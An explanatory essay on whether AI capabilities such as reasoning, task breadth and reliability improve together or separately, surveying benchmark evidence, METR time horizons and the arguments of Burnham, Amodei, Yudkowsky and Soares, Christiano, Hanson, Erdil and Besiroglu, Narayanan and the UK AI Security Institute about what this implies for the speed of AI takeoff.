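# Do AI capabilities advance together or separately, and what does that mean for the speed of AI progress?

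## What it means for AI capabilities to be separate and bottlenecked

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write text and computer code, answer questions and solve mathematical problems. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and on practice problems. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model is nearly always better than its predecessor at something. Researchers disagree about how far it also tends to be better at everything else.

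The disagreement is about capability dimensions, which are kinds of ability that can in principle improve without the others. Three of these come up constantly: reasoning, task breadth and reliability. Reasoning means working through a problem in steps to reach an answer that the model has not simply memorised. Task breadth is the range of work that a system can do to a given standard. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Suppose one system always solves the same half of its tasks, while another solves every task on half of its attempts. Both average 50%, but users can learn which tasks to give the first system.

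Models gain their abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the text on the internet, and so absorbs facts, grammar and habits of argument. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. The Indian Express gives the example of a model that works through thousands of mathematics problems and learns which methods lead to right answers. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily and automatically. Both stages use compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model.

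*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) traces performance differences between AI systems to three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Any of these can become a bottleneck, which is an input or ability whose shortage currently limits progress, so that adding more of anything else helps little. For example, a developer with idle chips and no useful new data has a data bottleneck, which more chips will not relieve.

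### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls AI progress "bottlenecked" may have any of three claims in mind, and it helps to give them names.

- **Separate movement:** from one model to the next, one ability can rise while another stays where it was.
- **Separate limits:** a different input holds back each ability, for instance compute for reasoning and data for task breadth.
- **Joint need:** useful work takes several abilities at once, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. The extreme case is weakest-link production, in which the slowest or worst part limits the whole.

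None of these follows from the others. In an invented example, two generations of a model, A and B, each get scores out of 100 for reasoning, reliability and task breadth, in that order.

| The only claim that holds | Model A | Model B | What limits the abilities | What customers' work needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate movement | 40, 40, 40 | 80, 40, 40 | Compute, for all three | One ability at a time |
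| Separate limits | 40, 40, 40 | 80, 80, 80 | A different input for each | One ability at a time |
| Joint need | 40, 40, 40 | 80, 80, 80 | Compute, for all three | All three at once |

In the top row, the developer used all its new compute to improve reasoning. The same compute would have improved reliability or breadth just as much, so the scores diverged because of how the developer allocated it, and no ability has a limit of its own. Customers who only want puzzles solved get the full benefit.

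In the middle row, reasoning depends on compute, reliability on engineers who hunt down errors, and breadth on data from new professions. The developer's budget buys these in fixed proportions, so the scores rise together even though they have different causes. In the bottom row, the customer wants someone to run a company's accounts, which takes all three abilities, but compute improves all three together, so no weak ability holds the work back.

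The middle and bottom rows have identical scores, so a chart showing every ability improving together is evidence against abilities moving separately, but it doesn't settle questions about inputs or about what work requires. To learn about inputs, researchers have to change one and measure which abilities change.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, succeeded at different parts of the company's own research. Working alone, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Their ability was therefore uneven across one job at one time. We can't tell from these figures whether the three rates will rise at different speeds, or whether raising the low ones would take a different input or just a better model.

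They are relevant to joint need, since a research project takes all of these activities, and OpenAI describes people as still central to its research. But people can also reduce joint need. The economist Alex Imas told The Indian Express that most jobs bundle many tasks, and that a worker whose job is partly automated may have more time for bigger things. When a person does what the model cannot, the model's weakest ability limits how independently it can work more than how useful it is.

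### How researchers put numbers on ability

Most evidence about these claims comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is better. To address this, the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like an IQ score, the ECI is meant to measure a broad underlying ability, and a highly specialised model can score low on it while being very good in its own field.

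The other measure that recurs in this debate is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of about an hour asked for a program to convert data from one format to another, and one of eight hours for a much faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies. Models then attempted the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

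p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The shallower the curve, the shorter the 80% horizon is relative to the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

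GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long GPT-5 worked, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its 50% average thus came from consistent success on easier tasks and consistent failure on harder ones, so a time horizon, even at 80%, is only a rough guide to reliability.

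The 50% and 80% horizons can also advance separately. In late 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two seem to have moved separately here, but METR's test suite had few long tasks, and METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

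Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the new horizon at about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the new doubling time at 3.6 months.

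The time horizon covers a narrow range of work. METR draws its standard tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure concerned only software, at a success rate no employer would accept, and that the same model was close to the existing trend on the ECI. METR also warned that its suite could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours. Still, a model can be far ahead on one measure and ordinary on a broader one, so any single number for AI progress depends on which measure is chosen.

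### Where the idea of uneven ability came from

In 1988, before modern language models, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that people see and move very well without effort because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine those abilities. Abstract thought is recent, and he thought it seems hard only because people are bad at it.

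Erdil makes this argument more exact. The brain performs very roughly 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so a human education uses something like 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems already use more compute than that, and far more data. They would be superhuman at everything if their algorithms were as good as the brain's, so the brain must have better algorithms for some things. These are most likely ancient skills that mattered a great deal for survival, such as perception and movement. Erdil expected AI to master software engineering and the abstract parts of research early, and plumbing and surgery late.

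Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, thinks the pattern is mostly a selection effect. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find neither kind interesting, so they focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. Among those tasks alone, human and machine difficulty will always look opposed. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is one general skill. AI might be better at chess than at law because a computer can grade millions of chess games at once, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments.

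Both accounts fit the strong progress in coding and mathematics, which are recent human skills and also easy to check. They make different predictions about open-ended research, which is recent but hard to check. METR's November 2026 update included an open-ended research task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This is only one task, but the result fits Narayanan's suggestion about checking better than it fits the evolutionary account.

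The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023 with the working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which appeared in a journal in March 2026. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group staff to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in how to instruct it. On 18 tasks that involved inventing and marketing a product, people with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than people without it, worked about 25% faster, and received ratings about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

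Another task required participants to combine a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. Of the people without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the lesson. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clue, and many consultants followed its answer. The researchers had picked this task because they expected GPT-4 to fail on it, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are. It does show that a model can do one task and fail at another that an expert finds similarly difficult, and that experts may not recognize which one the model can do.

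Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for the same quality in the models themselves. He contrasted it with human development, in which many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. The Indian Express illustrates this jaggedness with two events. AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer told leading chatbots that a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised walking there. Jaggedness is unevenness compared with the human pattern. It describes a model's abilities at one moment, so a jagged model can still improve at everything at the same rate.

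### Why sudden gains depend on the answer

If one general ability drives most progress, a training method that raised it would improve coding, medicine and legal work in the same release. A large enough improvement would be a discontinuity, meaning a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If each ability instead has its own limit, a method that removes one limit leaves the others in place, so general gains have to arrive piece by piece.

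This is more complicated when a task needs several abilities at once. Suppose the invented model scores 80 on reasoning and 40 on reliability and breadth, and its weakest score determines its value for running a company's accounts. Its value is 40, and customers noticed no improvement when its reasoning score doubled to 80. If a single release then raises the other two scores to 80, the model's value for this work doubles, even though its reasoning had reached 80 some time earlier.

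This affects how people expect takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, to go. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the increase, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. The estimate also rests on well-defined tasks that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can test little of this.

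In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the odds at somewhat less than even that developers will build an AI in 2027 that can fully automate AI research. Such a system would have to choose which experiments are worth running as well as write the code for them. If AI speeds up the coding but not the choice of experiments, people still have to decide what to try next before the research can continue.

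## The case that one general ability drives most progress

Some researchers expect AI to get better at choosing experiments as it gets better at writing code, because they think both depend on the same general ability. They have different reasons for this view, and only one of those reasons suggests a sudden jump.

### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, it published a table in which the model led the field on nineteen benchmarks. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought this was statistically odd because the benchmarks supposedly measure different things. But a model that gains on one benchmark usually gains on most of the others. A general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in many test scores, therefore fits the data well.

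In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham gives two possible explanations for why AI capabilities advance together. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how good a model is at many tasks, even ones with nothing obvious in common. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and improving each one takes completely unrelated work. Developers do all of it because customers want models that can do a lot.

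The two worlds produce much the same scores. In either one, a rough formula for the score s of model i on benchmark j is

s_ij ≈ w_j × g_i

where w_j is how strongly that benchmark responds to improvement and g_i is a number that belongs to the model. In the deep world, g_i is an ability. In the contingent world, it is roughly how much the developer had spent on everything by the time the model came out. A later model from a richer company has a higher g_i in both cases, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which kind of number it is.

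Abilities that no developer has tried to improve get better anyway in the deep world, but mostly don't in the contingent world. To tell which world we are in, Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and hasn't leaked into training data, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they don't know what counts as unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

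AI history has examples of capabilities advancing separately and of capabilities advancing together. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. Early large language models, after only pretraining on fairly unfiltered web pages, overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. Anthropic's models of the time were unusually good at agentic tasks but unexceptional at advanced mathematics, where the company had invested less. Developers were also spending heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if every ability rose together. But buying that data doesn't rule out a lot of transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

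Even if Burnham is wrong and the world is deep, progress could still be gradual. In a deep world, a new model will be better across the board, but the underlying ability could rise by only a tiny amount each year.

### More compute for one training process

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the same few factors explain why so many scores rise. He set out this view in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and defended it in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He argues that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of compute, the amount, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he concludes that AI gets predictably better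 at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks.

Amodei's main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little to help it predict other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI used a broad collection of web pages, and the model began to do things nobody had trained it to do. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, which was in effect a crude linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks, and that skills will transfer widely once the tasks are varied enough.

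In programming contests, general models are displacing specialised ones. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for high-school students, OpenAI built a special version of its o1 model with hand-designed contest strategies, and it finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI's later general-purpose model o3 reached a gold-medal score on the same contest without those strategies. In 2025 the company entered only general-purpose models, which beat all but five of the 330 human contestants (The Decoder, 2025). The best of these models had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. About a month after the 2025 informatics contest, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at a university programming contest, one more than the best human team. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said the company had not trained any model specifically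 for the university contest.

General models have also outscored specialised ones on some scientific tasks. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) introduced a very large general model and compared it with a specialised biology model that had learned from the same biological data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, against 2.57 for the specialised model, and 72.70 against 19.79 on a task about enzyme functions. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) introduced a benchmark that requires models to combine scientific knowledge with images and details from experiments. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0%.

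This is decent evidence against building a separate system for each field, but it is weaker evidence for a single ability.

Contest mathematics and contest programming are both verifiable tasks, and a model not trained for a particular contest may still have practised on thousands of similar problems. Intern-S1-Pro was larger than its rival as well as more general, and its developers had reworded the biological data to read more fluently, so generality may not explain the whole performance gap. We would also see these results in a contingent world, where one company pays to put many skills into one model.

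Patel asked Amodei why companies would build practice environments to teach models to use Excel or a web browser if models were close to learning as people do. Amodei answered that the aim is to collect enough variety for the training to transfer to other skills, and that pretraining never aimed to cover every skill either. He said that training on verifiable tasks already improves performance on other tasks. But he admitted to one basic doubt, about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

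The scaling argument predicts improvement at nearly everything, at a pace that depends on compute. Amodei says that scores in reinforcement learning rise log-linearly with training, which means roughly

score ≈ a + b log C

where C is the amount of training and a and b are constants. Going from 10 units to 100 adds as many points as going from 100 to 1,000. Developers can't multiply their compute overnight either, since someone has to make the chips and build the data centres. Fairly smooth growth in compute, put through a smooth curve, gives smooth growth in ability. That can still be fast: Amodei put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

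Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that making models another hundred times larger would help but wouldn't transform what they can do, and that the field has to return to research for new ideas (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). If he is right, the next large gain depends on a new idea, and new ideas may come at irregular intervals.

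### A threshold or a missing piece

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a sudden general gain is likely. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that measures such as METR's time horizon have risen smoothly, but argue that a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect.

They compare it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to k neutrons in the next round. Starting from a million neutrons, a thousand rounds leave about 43 if k is 0.99 and about 21 billion if k is 1.01. A little extra uranium makes this difference, even though each collision works the same way.

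Yudkowsky and Soares think something like this happened to human intelligence. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees came nowhere near doing so. Size may not be the only reason. Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* takes the growth of hominid brains as a sign that additional brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because its wiring was improving.

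*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* describes general ability as the power to learn, more than the amount a system knows. It gives the example of two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and could even help to plan another town's streets. The paper's lesson from AlphaGo also differs from Burnham's: a fairly general method can produce a narrow system. The trained program could only play Go, but a variant of its learning method later mastered chess and Atari games.

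No one knows what AI might lack. Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and say there could be a dozen other candidates. Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* (2026) reports little sign that models improved with practice when they played a complex board game repeatedly, so they still seemed to lack the ability to keep learning. It is unknown whether fixing this would make AI better at everything at once or only at tasks that need practice.

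In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues more specifically that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack and which developers make up for with huge amounts of compute and engineering. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system. People with the same basic brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, and a person can learn within hours to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control. Byrnes guesses that once an AI method of this kind does anything impressive, reaching superhuman ability at essentially everything would take at most about 30 more person-years of research. He doesn't think this would require the AI to improve itself.

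This is the only version of the one-ability view that directly predicts a sudden general jump, and it is also the hardest to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows how far away the threshold is, so years of smooth progress neither support their view nor count against it. Byrnes's view is easier to prove wrong, because he predicts that language models will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

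### Would developers have found it already?

The main objection comes from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, whom Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for doing science or building up a culture, so a few simple changes might make them much better at both. AI developers, however, are always trying to make their systems more useful. They should find the simple improvements early and make them in small steps, so usefulness should rise fairly continuously.

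In a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, reached humans by adding a modest number of genes to something like a chimpanzee (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He concluded that some small changes must bring wide generality, and that AI developers could come across one. He also argued that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI methods but broke the trend of progress in Go. He conceded, though, that today's training methods lead somewhat more towards broad, shallow and gradual progress than evolution did.

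Ngo thinks Christiano's objection depends on two doubtful assumptions. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to AI. These are rough guesses, and Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. But researchers do overlook things. For example, many dismissed neural networks, the basis of all current language models, after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Byrnes admits that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, and can offer only a few examples, such as wheels on suitcases.

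Ngo adds that growing compute could make a late discovery more abrupt. Suppose ability is the product of compute and the quality of the method, and someone finds a method three times as good. The discovery would raise ability from 10 to 30 with 10 units of compute, but from 1,000 to 3,000 with 1,000 units. If compute and method were added instead, the same discovery would matter less as compute grew. Ngo suspects that multiplication is now closer to the truth. If so, the smooth growth in compute behind the scaling argument would enlarge any jump from a missing piece.

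There is a separate reason to doubt the comparison with evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Culture let humans keep and build on what earlier generations had learned, which could explain much of their sudden gain. Language models already have that benefit because they start with a vast written record. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, but they say there may be another threshold.

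Christiano's objection seems strongest for abilities that developers can measure. In coding, for example, they notice small gains and pursue them at once, which leaves little for a single discovery to add. The objection is weaker for abilities that developers can't score and only hope will improve as they train on what they can. Ngo thinks this habit could lead them to repeat evolution's mistakes. Judgment about which experiments are worth running is hard to score, so a simple change that greatly improved it could go unnoticed for longer.

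## The case that each ability has its own limit

Judgment about experiments is one of many abilities that developers find hard to score. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, thinks this difficulty largely explains why AI improves at different tasks at different rates. Other researchers attribute the uneven progress to a lack of experience in real workplaces, or to the large number of separate advances that intelligence requires. They all expect other obstacles to remain after one is removed.

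### Tasks that are easy to check

A Sudoku takes a while to solve and very little time to check. Many tasks have this property, and Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A check takes seconds.
- A computer can run many checks at once.
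- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

These conditions matter because reinforcement learning trains a model on its scored attempts. If a check takes ten seconds, a thousand computers can score about 8.6 million attempts a day. Wei contrasts this with a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test for healthiness. A developer could therefore use the same compute on coding and on nutrition and make far more progress in coding.

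Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But Wei also says a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so there is hardly any comparison group. METR's November 2026 results are a better test because they cover both work that meets the conditions and work that doesn't. Models did far better on software than on the open-ended research task.

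People can also make some tasks easier to check, though not the diet. With an answer key, a computer can grade a mathematics problem instantly, and with a good set of test cases it can grade code without anyone reading it. For tasks like these, the bottleneck is preparing the checks, which developers can pay for.

### Experience that comes only from real work

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who doubts that reasoning is one general skill, thinks AI often has to learn a job by doing it. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange from April 2025, he argues that many failures of systems that drive or book travel appear only in real use. Developers have to wait for those failures to happen, and people are reluctant to use a system while it is still unreliable, especially if its mistakes could do serious damage. Narayanan found AI tools that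 write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, partly because a poor report does less damage than a wrong purchase.

Small details of a job can cause the same problem. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. The essay argues that employers value people because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their job. If AI needs a new training process for each part, the range of tasks it can do can grow only as fast as developers build those processes.

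Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, thought transfer might get around this. In Cotra's example, 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000.

Cotra also questioned whether reliability is a separate obstacle. Models were already superhuman at some tasks but poor at noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If those two abilities reached human level, they could prevent errors in many professions, and developers might not have to collect data for each profession. Cotra thought AI's jaggedness might then disappear all at once.

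Narayanan doubted that better reasoning could make up for poor understanding of context, and gave the example of playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. Narayanan let the chatbot go first, won every time, and asked it why. The answers tended to miss that players in a chat take turns instead of moving at the same time. OpenAI's o3-mini did somewhat better than GPT-4o, but its answer was still confused. This is a small test of models that are now old, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o3-mini could support either side.

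Narayanan named results that would count against the speed limit. One was developers producing an ability such as driving or wedding planning mostly in a lab. Another was an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping, even if it was slow and expensive. AThird was a general assistant, arriving in 2025 or 2026, that could handle email and book flights without special preparation. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July 2026, Narayanan still thought that an agent could be any two of general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three.

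Narayanan also argues in the talk that organisations will take decades to adapt to AI, much as factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. But slow adaptation would delay the effects of AI even if one general ability drove all its progress, so his claim about learning is the one that bears on whether each ability has its own limit.

### Thousands of small advances

The economist Robin Hanson expects piecemeal progress for a broader reason. He and Yudkowsky began debating this in 2008, when Yudkowsky thought an AI could go from modest ability to far beyond human level within weeks or even hours. In a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that "intelligence" is just a name for doing well on average across many mental tasks. He argued that a system that does well at most of them probably needs thousands of good modules, each with a particular job, so "there's no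 one place to improve it."

Hanson compares this to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and will be powerful. That person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry in a workshop and using it to rule the town. Industry took thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in different places had to put them to use.

The general factor in benchmark scores doesn't rule this out. Hanson points out that even independent modules would produce one, because each task uses many modules and different tasks share some of them. Suppose there are N modules, each task uses k of them chosen at random, and a model's score on a task is the average quality of the modules it uses. Two tasks then have about k²/N modules in common, and the correlation between their scores is roughly

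r ≈ k / N

If there are 1,000 modules and each task uses 500, the correlation between scores on two tasks is about 0.5, even though no module's quality depends on any other's. As in Burnham's contingent world, developers would have to improve the modules separately.

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson gives historical evidence that innovation rarely comes in large lumps. Locomotives became faster and more efficient mostly through small improvements. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a fairly small share of all citations. (Citations measure attention, which is a weak guide to how much an idea improves a machine.) Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole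 system.

Language models may be such an example. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with what happened and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall. Some readers disagreed. One pointed out that Hanson had admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered knowledge by hand, and argued that Hanson's view implied neural networks couldn't work. Readers also disagreed about whether recent progress came from a few big ideas, such as the simple design behind OpenAI's GPT models, or from the hundreds of small improvements that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described.

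Both descriptions seem partly right. Engineers made many small improvements, but to a single training process that taught models thousands of skills. Pretraining therefore gave them a single place to improve intelligence, and Hanson had thought there was none. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that the abilities models still lack are more specialised and less related to each other than the ones they gained from pretraining. If so, Hanson's account may fit the coming years better than the past few.

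### Counting the missing abilities

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding a company that aims to automate all work, tried to estimate how much remains. They explained their reasoning to Patel in the 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*.

The argument starts from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Between AlexNet and the largest models of 2025, training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (one billion to ten billion times). By the argument's rough count, AI gained three big abilities in that time: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, which includes coding and mathematics. That is about one for every three orders of magnitude, or one every three years.

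Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI might still need three more abilities: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and understanding images and other media as fully as people do. But they expected compute to grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before chip factories, power plants and data centres took up a substantial share of the world's output. If each new ability needed as much compute growth as before, that would be enough for about one more. Erdil expected AI to be able to do every remote job by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner.

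This estimate depends heavily on how one counts abilities. If coding and mathematics count as separate from reasoning, AI gained five abilities instead of three, and the same remaining compute would be enough for nearly two more. The count also doesn't show that abilities have separate limits, because compute helped produce all of them, and one general ability that crossed a series of thresholds would give the same count. The case for separate limits comes from Besiroglu's further claim that each new ability also depends on its own supporting innovations.

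Patel objected that some abilities had needed little extra compute. Making a pretrained model good at conversation took only about 1% more, and reinforcement learning for reasoning also took a small share of the total. Using a computer independently might need just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning seemed easy to add only because so much of the work was already done. Someone who tried to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, a vast amount of text and much more efficient ways to run the model. Independent action may also look easy in hindsight, after years of similar work.

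Erdil's example was an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had read plenty about the game and could probably have told a player how to get through Mount Moon, a cave, but when it played, it was stuck there for 48 hours. Knowing what to do and doing it seemed to be separate abilities, at least in that model. Besiroglu said it would be a substantial surprise if AI could finish an unfamiliar new game that nobody had written guides to.

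*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that different abilities also need very different amounts of compute. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents do. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution has made people good at. To do all remote work, AI would then need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. Erdil therefore estimated a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it takes ten or less.

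### Which limits have moved since 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, made a more systematic list of what was missing. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues drew on published research, expert interviews and a workshop. They concluded that in September 2025 AI still struggled with certain types of task and lacked reliability, adaptability and original insight. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists three difficult types of task: those that are hard to check, take people a long time, or involve messy surroundings.

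The table sets these limits beside the bottlenecks that AISI, Wei, Narayanan and Cotra propose.

| Ability | Proposed bottleneck | What would relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | No quick and accurate way to score attempts | Answer keys, test cases or other checks that people prepare in advance |
| Long tasks | Small errors that add up over many steps | Models that notice and correct their own mistakes |
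| Work in messy surroundings | Too little experience of real workplaces | Wider use, realistic simulations, or transfer from games and code |
| Reliability | Training that rewards confident answers, and poor awareness of what the model doesn't know | Training that rewards admitting uncertainty, and better self-checking |
| Adaptability | Models that stop learning when developers release them | Room for more information in each task, or methods that let models keep learning |
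| Original insight | No agreed test of a good new idea | Problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs |

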